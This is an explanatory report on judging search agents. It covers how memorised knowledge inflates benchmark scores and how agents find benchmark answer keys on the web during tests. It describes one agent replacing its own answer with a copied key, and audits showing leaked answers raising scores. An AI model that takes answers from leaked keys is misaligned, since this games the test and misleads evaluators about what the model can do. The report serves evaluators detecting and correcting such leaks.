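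Li has released the questions, so the training data of future models may include them. An evaluator who wants to use the size line on those models should start with a new set of questions. The software that produced the originals can generate one about different people and places in a few hours.

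## Judging search agents when the model may already know the answer

Evaluators test search agents to measure how well the agents find information they don't already have. An agent whose model already knows the answer can answer correctly without searching. It can also search just to confirm what it knows. If the question asks who won the Rosenblatt Award, for example, the agent can search for "Michio Sugeno Rosenblatt Award", which takes less skill than finding the winner without already knowing the name.

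A model that already knows the answer to a question can get it right without searching well, so the question confounds a test of search, wherever the model learned the answer. Large models know more of the answers than small ones, so prior knowledge raises their scores more.

### SimpleQA scores with search

Models differ much less on SimpleQA when they can search the web than when they answer closed-book. Wei and colleagues measured closed-book accuracy of 38.2% for GPT-4o and 8.6% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Versions of the same two models with web search scored 90% and 88%, according to OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025). Search cut the gap from almost 30 points to 2.

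Models with only 4 billion parameters reach similar scores. *Jan-nano Technical Report* (Dao and Vu, 2025) describes how Menlo Research trained Qwen3-4B to search. The model practised with a simulated search engine on 10,325 questions that each took two to four steps, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. Jan reports 91.1% for a later model, Jan-v1, and Kellogg transcribes a chart that compares Jan-v1 with other agents. DeepSeek gives figures for its own much larger models.

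| Agent with search | Parameters | SimpleQA accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra search training | 4 billion | 59.2 | Dao and Vu |
| DeepSeek | 671 billion | 78.2 | Dao and Vu |
| Jan-nano | 4 billion | 80.7 | Dao and Vu |
| Jan-nano-128k | 4 billion | 83.2 | Dao and Vu |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 billion | 86.3 | Kellogg |
| Qwen3-4B, July 2025 version | 4 billion | 86.5 | Kellogg |
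| GPT-4o mini search preview | undisclosed | 88 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o search preview | undisclosed | 90 | OpenAI |
| Perplexity Pro | undisclosed | 90.6 | Kellogg |
| Jan-v1 | 4 billion | 91.1 | Jan |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 671 billion | 97.1 | DeepSeek |

Readers can easily mistake a score like Jan-v1's 91.1% for a closed-book one. Jan credits "model scaling and fine-tuning" and doesn't mention search beside the figure, but Kellogg's instructions for running the model include attaching a search tool. A model with 4 billion parameters that scored 91.1% without search would almost certainly have memorised the answers, since Faghih and colleagues measured 3.0% for the larger Qwen-3 8B. With search, the score is unremarkable. Dao and Vu's comparison lists Jan-nano's 83.2% above GPT-4.5's 62.5%, but this is of little use for judging either model because only Jan-nano had search.

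Scores near 90% leave little room for agents to differ. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so an agent that answered all the others correctly would score about 97%. DeepSeek's agent has already reached that score. Chance can produce a gap of about 1.3 points between two agents near 90% on the full 4,326 questions, or 2.6 points on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified. Jan-v1's half-point lead over Perplexity Pro is therefore no evidence that it searches better. *CORE-Bench*, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computational research, has the same problem. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that agents with statistically indistinguishable accuracy on CORE-Bench still differed in efficiency and reliability.

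The search software can matter more than the model. Dao and Vu report 78.2% and DeepSeek reports 97.1% for different versions of a model of the same size, using different tools. Dao and Vu left known bugs in their search software and estimate that fixing some of them could raise Jan-nano's score above 85%. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), replacing the models' built-in search with Exa, another search service, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score and sharply lowered those of two Gemini models. Agents are comparable only if they use the same tools, or if the evaluator intends to compare complete products.

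Harder questions separate agents better. Each of the 1,266 questions in OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark combines several obscure clues that together identify one short answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 97.1% on SimpleQA but 40.1% on BrowseComp. *WebSailor* (2025) reports that BrowseComp scores in one family of agents rose steadily with size, from 3.3% with 3 billion parameters to 12.0% with 72 billion. By October 2026, small agents scored much higher on BrowseComp. *Glasseek* (2026) reports 61.6% for an agent with 9 billion parameters, close to GPT-5.2's 65.8%. But a harder benchmark doesn't remove the confound, because models can have memorised the answers to hard questions too.

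### Splitting the score into known and unknown questions

An evaluator can run each model closed-book first, label the questions it answers correctly as known, and then mark the two groups separately when the agent searches. If k is the known share, then

accuracy = k × accuracy on known questions + (1 − k) × accuracy on unknown questions

Suppose a large and a small model answer the same 1,000 questions with the same search tools.

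| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions | 600 | 100 |
| Answered correctly with search | 582 (97%) | 95 (95%) |
| Unknown questions | 400 | 900 |
| Answered correctly with search | 320 (80%) | 738 (82%) |
| Total accuracy | 90.2% | 83.3% |

The large model leads by 6.9 points only because it can answer more of the questions from memory. The small model is 2 points more accurate on the questions it can't answer from memory. If the large model could answer only 10% of the questions from memory and kept the same accuracy on each group, it would score 0.10 × 97% + 0.90 × 80% = 81.7%, which is below the small model's score.

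OpenAI's two models may be a real example. Suppose that, with search, each answers 97% of its known questions correctly. Their accuracy on unknown questions is then

GPT-4o: (90 − 0.382 × 97) / 0.618 ≈ 85.7%

GPT-4o mini: (88 − 0.086 × 97) / 0.914 ≈ 87.2%

The smaller model is slightly ahead. The order reverses if both models answer less than about 94% of their known questions correctly with search, and OpenAI doesn't publish the actual percentage. The search versions are also separately tuned models, so their closed-book scores could differ from those Wei and colleagues measured.

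### Why the unknown questions differ in difficulty

The 80% and 82% in the invented example come from different sets of questions. The large model's 400 unknown questions are about facts too obscure for it to have learned. A fact that appears on only a few web pages is hard to learn in training and often hard to find by searching. The small model's 900 unknown questions include many about facts that are better documented and easier to find.

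Suppose the large model knows everything the small one knows. Then both know 100 of the questions, only the large model knows another 500, and neither knows the remaining 400. The small model's 738 correct answers could be split between the 500 and the 400 in many ways.

| Small model's accuracy on the 500 that only the large model knows | Small model's accuracy on the 400 that neither knows | Large model's accuracy on the same 400 |
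|---|---|---|
| 92% (460 correct) | 69.5% (278 correct) | 80% |
| 83.6% (418 correct) | 80% (320 correct) | 80% |
| 78% (390 correct) | 87% (348 correct) | 80% |

The small model is the better searcher on the shared questions only if it answers fewer than 83.6% of the 500 correctly. Those 500 facts are probably much easier to find than the other 400, so the large model is more likely to be the better searcher, despite its lower accuracy on unknown questions.

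The fair comparison therefore uses the 400 questions that neither model knows. The evaluator should identify them by testing each model closed-book several times, because one wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. With 400 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between agents scoring 70% and 80% is about 6 points. Using all of SimpleQA would leave about 1,730 such questions and halve the margin.

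Faulty questions also collect in this group. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that learned the correct fact is marked wrong and appears not to know it. If all 30 of the faulty questions in a set of 1,000 end up among the 400, they make up 7.5% of the group, and a perfect agent would score 92.5%. Very knowledgeable models also leave few questions to test. The highest closed-book score that Epoch AI has recorded on SimpleQA Verified is 94%, so any comparison involving that model would have at most 60 questions left, many of them possibly faulty.

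A simpler method is to subtract the closed-book score from the score with search. *REDSearcher* (2026), which introduces a search agent, recommends this gain as a better guide to search skill than the score with search alone. The agent scored lowest of the compared systems without tools and improved a great deal with them. Its developers suggest that the other systems' closed-book scores could come from wider training or from overlap with the benchmarks.

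But the gain favours models that know little. In the example, the large model gains 30.2 points and the small one 73.3, although the large model could have gained at most 40. Dividing each gain by the maximum possible gain gives 75.5% for the large model and 81.4% for the small one. This corrects for the large model's lower limit, but the two percentages still describe questions of different difficulty.

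### Closed-book baselines on BrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measures how much leading agents already know, then tests them on questions whose answers they are unlikely to know. The researchers first tested six models without tools on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. A question counted as answered if at least one of a model's four attempts was correct, a measure called pass@4. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the models answered 38.9% of the questions on average. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest BrowseComp score without tools, at 44.5%.

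Pass@4 is a generous measure of knowledge. A model that gets a question right on 10% of attempts has a 34% chance of at least one success in four, so MiniMax's score on a single attempt would be lower. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also answered with reasoning switched off, while the GLM and Kimi models could reason first. Since V4-Pro loses about 13 points on SimpleQA Verified without reasoning, its closed-book score here probably understates its knowledge.

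The researchers call the agents' reliance on what they already know "intrinsic knowledge dependence" and say that it is not merely contamination. A model with wide general knowledge can answer a benchmark question it has never seen, so removing copies of the benchmark from the training data would not stop this reliance.

This is true, but it doesn't rule out contamination. MiniMax M2.5 has 230 billion parameters, the fewest of the open models in the study, yet it answered far more BrowseComp questions closed-book than Kimi-K2.6, which has a trillion parameters and scored 25.5%. A score that high for a model's size is a warning sign of exposure. Closed-book accuracy on BrowseComp has also risen fast. *WebSailor* reports 0.5% to 0.6% for three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, all released before the benchmark. The newer models are much larger and reason better, so exposure may not be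 the cause of the rise, but we can't tell whether it is from closed-book scores alone.

### Removing the supporting documents

The researchers next tested what agents do when a search can't find the answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp that comes with a fixed library of labelled documents, and deleted every document that supported a correct answer. The agents could still search, but they found only irrelevant pages and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

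| Model | Closed-book, pass@4 (%) | Searching without supporting documents, pass@4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a useless search engine than with none. On average, the agents still gave at most a quarter of the answers they could give closed-book. The researchers conclude that agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses and lose confidence in correct ones when search doesn't confirm them.

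Differences in the prompts may explain part of the fall. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. A model that followed both instructions would guess the answers to some questions closed-book but withhold those answers after a failed search. The hard negatives could also mislead an agent that would have answered correctly if the search had returned nothing. Repeating the closed-book test with the search prompt would show how much the instructions matter.

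The origin of the queries partly supports the researchers' interpretation. They traced the key information in each query to its first appearance, either in a retrieved document or in the model's own reasoning. For every model, more than half of the queries contained information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, the agents used that evidence within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

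A model may base a query on its own reasoning without knowing the answer, just as a person who knows nothing about a question thinks of candidates and checks them one by one. To show that agents are verifying remembered answers, the researchers would need to count how often an early query already contains the correct answer.

### Questions about recent facts

LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions that depend on facts published within 90 days of its construction. The researchers drew events from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes, and left out the most widely reported events. For each event, annotators wrote a question with several clues, at least one of them recent. One question is about an eight-minute film released in March 2026. It describes the film's production companies without naming them. For one company, the clue is its link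 to a budgeting method from the 1970s.

Reviewers dropped a question if older pages could replace all the recent ones, if it had more than one valid answer, or if any of three annotators solved it within 30 minutes. None of the 11 models tested answered more than 2% of the questions closed-book.

With search, the models scored 28.0% to 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The researchers describe the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but their published scores give drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6. To check whether the new questions were harder, they had another group of people attempt both sets, working for at least two hours before giving up. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. The researchers conclude that the agents scored lower on the new questions because memory no longer helped them.

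The decomposition offers a way to test this. If known answers were the only cause, an agent should score as well on LiveBrowseComp as on the BrowseComp questions it didn't know. Assuming that it answered every known question correctly gives the lowest possible accuracy on the unknown ones:

accuracy on unknown questions = (BrowseComp score − known share) / (1 − known share)

For Kimi-K2.6, this is (62.4 − 25.5) / 0.745 = 49.5%. Removing the questions it already knew would therefore lower its score by at most 12.9 points, but the score dropped by 30.7. The next table repeats the calculation for every model with closed-book results on BrowseComp-Plus.

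| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Drop (points) | Most that known answers could explain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 11.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 | 9.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 | 31.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 9.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 | 11.2 |

Known answers could account for almost all of MiniMax's drop but less than half of every other model's. Using pass@4 as the known share makes these estimates likely to be too high, except perhaps for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had its reasoning switched off.

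Partial knowledge probably accounts for some of the rest. A model that can't answer a BrowseComp question from memory may still be able to identify the university or country a clue refers to, though less often when the question is about recent events. This advantage also comes from memory, but a closed-book test doesn't detect it.

The drop could also have causes unrelated to memory. A search engine may index recent, obscure pages poorly, and the study used only one. Agents may also have found copies of BrowseComp's answers online, a problem that *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines. And two sets of questions that people find equally hard may not be equally hard for agents, which read far more pages and make different mistakes. The drop therefore doesn't measure the effect of memory alone, although the low closed-book scores make LiveBrowseComp a much cleaner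 test of search than BrowseComp.

The researchers also argue that BrowseComp rankings don't reliably predict rankings on LiveBrowseComp's new questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. Much of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked last of the 11 models on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without it, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.92, so the two benchmarks rank the other ten models in nearly the same order.

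Models trained later will know some of today's recent facts. *LiveSearch* (2026) avoids this problem by asking financial questions whose answers change, such as a company's latest closing share price. A program works out the correct answer for each date, so an answer memorised on one day is usually wrong a few days later. Six models scored between 70.9% and 76.7%, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

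### Whether small models use what they retrieve

The invented small model's score of 82% on its unknown questions assumes that it could recognise an answer on a page. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found that some small models do this very badly. The main experiment tested four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from two older benchmarks, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Pandey first ran each model without documents to label its known questions. Each model then answered with passages from an ordinary retrieval program, and again with a passage chosen because it contained the text of the correct answer.

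The table gives accuracy on the 756 questions that had such a passage. The known shares in its first row cover the wider evaluation.

| | 360 million | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known share (%) | 1.3 | 9.0 | 13.6 | 18.5 |
| Unknown questions, ordinary retrieval (%) | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Unknown questions, passage containing the answer (%) | 0.0 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
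| Known questions, ordinary retrieval (%) | 0.0 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Known questions, passage containing the answer (%) | 0.0 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

Ordinary retrieval made every model worse overall, because the answers it spoiled outnumbered the ones it supplied. For the largest model, the result is

0.185 × 48.8% + 0.815 × 8.0% ≈ 15.5%

compared with 18.5% without documents. Telling a model that it could ignore the passages hardly helped. Passages containing the answer, by contrast, raised the largest model's accuracy to about 22.7%, a net gain of about 4 points. (The zeros for the smallest model's known questions are based on only 11 questions.)

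Pandey concludes that small models fail to use retrieved passages even when retrieval is perfect, but the passages in this test were probably far from perfect. The collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet Pandey found the text of the answer in it for 75.6% of the questions. Many of these matches must be coincidences. For example, a passage about Danish football contains the word "Denmark" but doesn't help a model answer which country the Jutland Peninsula is in. Pandey acknowledges that some passages mention the answer incidentally, and found that removing the lowest-scoring 15% changed little. But if most matches are incidental, a model is often right to answer that it can't tell from the passage.

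The scoring also gave no credit for a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Counting such answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. All four models were compressed to save memory, and none had been trained to search.

Small agents do far better with live web search and suitable training. Even before Menlo Research trained it further, Qwen3-4B scored 59.2% on SimpleQA with search. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports 69.9% on GAIA for a model with 3 billion parameters, similar to many larger agents. More parameters don't always help. In Dao and Vu's tests on a tenth of SimpleQA, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 71.0% and one with 8 billion scored 62.2%. The larger model tended to add date filters to its searches, which removed the pages it needed.

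Pandey's results are therefore poor evidence of a general limit on small models. But they show that an evaluator can't assume an agent keeps the answers it already knows, and must measure its accuracy on known questions as well as unknown ones.

### Contamination or knowledge?

In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) tried to keep prior knowledge out of an experiment on how much model size matters in each part of a search agent. A planning model broke each question into simpler ones, a searching model looked up the answers, and a third model wrote the final answer from the simpler questions and the searching model's reports. The third model was always Qwen3-32B, so differences in the score had to come from the other two.

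Before choosing Qwen3-32B, Cai and colleagues ran it and a DeepSeek model on the 3,869 test questions without retrieval. DeepSeek's answers exactly matched the reference answers on 36.65% of the questions, and Qwen's on 18.58%. Cai and colleagues take DeepSeek's score as a sign of substantial overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

A difference in general knowledge could produce the same gap. If the DeepSeek model was V4-Flash, which was used elsewhere in the study, it has about nine times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B. On Li's questions about obscure facts, a model nine times as large scores about 15 points higher on average, compared with the 18-point gap here. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that general knowledge could explain most of the gap. Both models could also have seen these benchmarks, which are old and public, in which case the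 gap would show only the difference in exposure. Testing both models on matched new questions would help to separate knowledge from exposure. If DeepSeek still led by about 18 points, the gap would reflect knowledge.

Choosing Qwen3-32B makes sense in either case, because a model that knows fewer answers depends more on the search reports. But it still knew almost a fifth of the answers. Cai and colleagues had already tried to remove questions that didn't need a search by dropping 256 that the planning model answered without searching. DeepSeek then answered more than 1,400 of the remaining questions closed-book, so an agent's decision to search is evidently a poor sign that it needed to.

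The same confound may affect their main result. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter planner with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the exact-match rate by 11.3 points, while the same change to the searching model raised it by only 2.6. Cai and colleagues attribute the larger gain to better decomposition. In one example, the small planner made a reasoning error when it had to find a man's paternal grandmother and requested his mother's identity instead of his father's.

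The planner's knowledge could also contribute. One question in their prompts asks what agreement was made by the country that includes the island of Niulakita. A planner that knows the island belongs to Tuvalu can search for Tuvalu directly, while one that doesn't needs an extra search, which may fail. Repeating the comparison on questions about facts that neither planner knows would separate the two effects.

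The result for the searching model is easier to interpret because the model received only simple questions and was instructed not to answer from memory. After training on selected examples from a stronger model, the 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 41.81%, about the same as V4-Flash (41.77%). Evidently, a small model can search well when something else does the planning.

### When prior knowledge deserves credit

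Someone who uses a search agent wants correct answers and doesn't mind whether the model already knew them. Using knowledge to guide a search is also a legitimate skill that saves time, as when a historian starts an archive search with likely names and places. In the LiveBrowseComp study, agents finished many BrowseComp questions in very few rounds of searching, but rarely did so with the recent questions.

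The total score is therefore the right measure of how often an agent will answer correctly on questions like the benchmark's, but it is less useful for people who ask other questions. The next table applies the accuracies from the invented example to three sets of questions. In practice, the accuracies would also change from set to set.

| Questions | Known to the large model | Known to the small model | Large model's accuracy | Small model's accuracy |
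|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's | 60% | 10% | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| About well-known facts | 90% | 50% | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| About events after both models' training | 0% | 0% | 80.0% | 82.0% |

A company should probably choose the large model if its customers ask about general knowledge. If they ask about this week's events or the company's own documents, the score on questions that neither model can answer from memory is more useful.

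Memorised answers deserve no credit in any of these cases, but they inflate an agent's score much less than a closed-book score. Suppose the large model had memorised 200 of its 600 known questions from the benchmark. Its closed-book accuracy without exposure would be 40% instead of 60%, an inflation of 20 points. With search, it would still have found the answers to about 80% of those 200, so its score would fall only from 90.2% to

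0.40 × 97% + 0.60 × 80% = 86.8%

which is an inflation of 3.4 points. The better an agent is at finding answers, the less it gains from having memorised them.

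## Answer keys that agents find on the web

A search agent can also find a benchmark's answers during the test by opening a web page that reproduces the benchmark. This is called search-time leakage. For example, an agent looking for the winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award might open a copy of SimpleQA's answer file instead of a list of winners.

An agent can copy answers from a benchmark's answer key on the web even if its training data was clean. A closed-book test doesn't reveal this. With search switched off, the model gets the question wrong, so the evaluator labels it unknown. If the agent then copies the answer from the web, that answer counts towards its accuracy on unknown questions, as if it had searched well. Matched new questions avoid the problem because their answer key isn't online.

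### Copies on Hugging Face

Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured the leak for Scale AI in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). In May and June 2025 they ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, choosing Perplexity because its service lets evaluators block sites and filter pages by date. They also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

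The researchers logged the address of every page the agents retrieved. They flagged a question if an address contained both "huggingface" and a form of the benchmark's name, such as "simpleqa". This check uses only the address, so it misses copies on other sites and can flag pages that don't show the question. For Humanity's Last Exam, the name string is just "hle", which also occurs in "athlete".

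| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam, flagged (%) | SimpleQA, flagged (%) | GPQA, flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

Han and colleagues summarise these rates as about 3%, but the SimpleQA rate is close to 1% (43 to 52 of the 4,326 questions).

Accuracy on the flagged questions fell by about 15% (presumably percentage points) when they were rerun with Hugging Face blocked. This is better evidence than a comparison of flagged and unflagged questions, which may differ in difficulty. On GPQA, for example, the agents were no more accurate on flagged questions than on the rest, but blocking the site still lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the questions flagged for it.

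Restricting access to the official datasets didn't help much. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA require users to request access on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some of these users had removed the canary string, a marker that lets developers find a benchmark and remove it from training data. In one log, Sonar Deep Research compared its own answer with the one in a copied key and chose the key's.

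### How far a leak moves the whole score

As with exposure in training, the effect on the total score is the share of leaked questions times the accuracy that the leak adds on them. If 3% of questions are leaked and the leak raises accuracy on them by 15 points, the total score rises by 0.45 points. The maximum gain depends on how many of the leaked questions the agent would have missed without the leak. With the same 3% leaked, an agent that would have answered 25% of them correctly can gain up to 2.25 points, and one that would have answered 90% correctly can gain up to 0.3.

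On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro answered all 52 flagged questions correctly and about 93% of the others. If it would also have answered 93% of the 52 without the copies on Hugging Face, the leak gave it about four extra correct answers and raised its overall score by 0.08 points. A gain of 15 points on the 52 would raise the overall score by 0.18 points. Two agents that score near 90% can differ by 1.3 points on the full benchmark by chance alone, so the copies explain very little of agents' high SimpleQA scores.

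The effect can be larger on BrowseComp, whose questions are much harder. *Glasseek* audited five open agents on it. It counted a leak only if a text pattern matched a query or page request aimed at a benchmark site and a language model judged that the returned text closely matched the question. It then compared accuracy with and without defences that filter web pages and restrict access to local files.

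| Agent | Questions with a leak (%) | Accuracy on them without defences (%) | Accuracy on them with defences (%) | Fall in whole score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 0.1 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 0.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 2.7 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 5.1 |

Agents-A1's score fell by 11.2% × (91.6 − 46.5) = 5.1 points, from 63.4% to 58.3%, which put it below the 61.6% scored by the developers' own agent. The developers give no leak rate for their agent, so the audit doesn't show how often it searched for copies of the benchmark.

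### Metadata, question text and explicit answers

The address of a page doesn't show whether the agent saw an answer there. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, published in June 2026, therefore separates three levels of leakage:

- Benchmark metadata: the search results include an address that suggests a benchmark copy or an exam site. The researchers matched addresses against a list of patterns.
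- Question text: the agent opens a page with the question's wording but not its answer. The researchers found the longest run of characters that the page and the question share, and divided it by the question's length.
- Explicit answer: the page pairs the question with its correct answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged this, with instructions to reject questions that were only similar.

Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the judge's explicit-answer flags on the MedQA benchmark. On part of another benchmark, Medbullets, the judge produced no false positives and found 83% of the leaks that people had found.

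The metadata level is much looser. Its patterns include all of GitHub and the words "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about a blood test could count as a leak. By this measure, 30% to 74% of questions had a leak, depending on the benchmark.

The main experiment used Tongyi Deep Research, a 30-billion-parameter agent from Alibaba, because it shows every query and page. The agent answered 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. The next table is calculated from the published counts and accuracies. "Estimated inflation" is the share of leaked questions multiplied by the difference in accuracy between leaked questions and the others. It assumes that the agent would have done equally well on both groups without the leak. The last column is the full score minus the accuracy on questions without metadata leakage.

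| Benchmark | Explicit answer found (%) | Accuracy on those questions (%) | Accuracy on the others (%) | Estimated inflation (points) | Full score minus score without metadata leakage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.7 | 97.1 | 91.1 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7 | 97.6 | 94.4 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| MedMCQA | 24.3 | 94.9 | 84.7 | 2.5 | −2.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9 | 73.9 | 40.3 | 0.3 | +3.0 |
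| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 2.0 | 100 | 23.3 | 1.5 | +4.1 |
| Medbullets | 3.0 | 88.9 | 75.8 | 0.4 | +1.8 |

The researchers report inflation of up to 4%, which appears to be the +4.1 for Humanity's Last Exam. Copied answers can account for at most 2 points of this, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions. The agent scored 29.2% on questions with metadata leakage and 20.8% on those without, but the groups had only 72 and 77 questions, so chance could easily produce that gap. The same comparison would imply that leakage lowered the scores on MedQA and MedMCQA.

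MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, is the clearest case of a serious leak. The estimate that leaked answers inflated the agent's score by 2.5 points would be too low if the agent mostly found answers to questions it was struggling with. If it would otherwise have answered only 72.5% of the leaked questions correctly, which is its accuracy on the whole benchmark without search, the inflation would be 5.4 points.

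Finding a question online without its answer didn't reliably help the agent answer it. On MedMCQA, the agent answered 61.7% of such questions correctly, well below its overall accuracy, perhaps because it searches for the exact wording when a question is hard. Finding the question's text is still a useful warning sign, because on four of the six benchmarks, an agent that had found it went on to find the answer at 2.5 to 6.7 times the usual rate.

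The researchers also ran three commercial agents on 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for nine and Valyu for none. Gemini already scored 97% without search, so even a 60% leak rate made little difference to its score, which was 99% with search.

Valyu searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. The researchers tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark based on PubMed abstracts. Their paper reports leaks on 65 of the questions in one place and on 78% in another. Some of these may not be leaks, since an agent that finds the article behind a question may just be searching well.

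### Auditing an agent's score

The evaluator starts by logging every query, every list of results and the full text of every page the agent reads. A log of addresses alone would miss answers that appear in search previews, and the pages can change later. The log should also include any files the agent opens on the computer running the test. Commercial agents often return only a summary and a list of links, so the evaluator has to download the pages separately and may not get the version the agent saw.

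The next step is to search that text for the benchmark's questions and answers. As in a search of training data, an ordinary source can look like a copy of a short factual question. The encyclopedia sentence "Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010" shares 49 consecutive characters with a 53-character SimpleQA question, a match of 92%. A page that also contains several unrelated SimpleQA questions is almost certainly a copy. A person or a language model needs to judge whether the remaining matches come from the benchmark.

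The evaluator then blocks the sources of the leaks in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 prints the company's blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam. The list covers whole sites, including Hugging Face and several that share study materials, as well as single pages such as research papers, a forum thread and a social media post. Anthropic also had another model read every transcript for leaks that got past the blocklist. Staff checked the transcripts it flagged and counted the answers as wrong when they confirmed a leak. An improved check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

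Finally, the evaluator reruns the affected questions with the sources blocked. Counting all those questions as wrong, as Anthropic did there, is simpler but usually too harsh. On BrowseComp, an improved check flagged 11 answers from a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents. When Anthropic updated the blocklist and reran those questions, eight of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell by 0.24 points, from 86.81% to 86.57%. If all 11 original answers were correct, counting them as wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points.

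Suppose an agent answers 902 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the audit flags 30 questions, of which the agent got 29 right. With the sources blocked, it gets 25 of the 30 right. The corrected score is

(902 − 29 + 25) / 1,000 = 89.8%

and the evaluator should report it beside the original 90.2%, along with the number of flagged questions and the blocklist. The zero-credit score would be 87.3%. It is important to rerun the flagged question that the agent got wrong as well. Agents don't give the same answers every time, and if the evaluator reruns only correct answers, chance can only lower the score.

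### What a blocklist misses and what it removes

If Hugging Face is blocked, agents can still find copies on other sites, such as the Rosenblatt question and answer in the SimpleQA paper. The Glasseek audit also found records of previous agents' attempts, which can contain the solution. A blocklist based on benchmark names will miss a page that discusses a question without naming the benchmark.

To look for leaks beyond Hugging Face, Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam were lower than with unrestricted search, so later pages seem to help. Some of them may contain copied questions, but others are legitimate newer sources. The filter also relies on each page's recorded publication date, so it can let through pages that have none.

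Blocking a site can also remove legitimate sources. If a question asks when a program's first version came out, the program's GitHub page may be the best place to look, so an agent that fails after GitHub is blocked may never have seen an answer key. Losing legitimate sources can leave agents worse off than having no search at all, as *LiveBrowseComp* found when it removed every supporting document.

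Running the unflagged questions with the same blocklist helps separate the two causes. In the invented example, the agent lost four correct answers on the 30 flagged questions. If its accuracy on the 970 unflagged questions also fell by 3 points, we would expect about one of those four losses to have a cause other than the leak. A second run of the unflagged questions without the blocklist would show how much of the 3-point fall was chance. Blocking single pages instead of whole sites removes fewer legitimate sources but lets more copies through.

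### Small and large agents

None of these studies compares small and large agents with the same training and search tools, so they don't show whether size affects leakage. In the Glasseek audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) had the lowest leak rate and Agents-A1 (35 billion) had the highest, but their developers also trained them to search in different ways.

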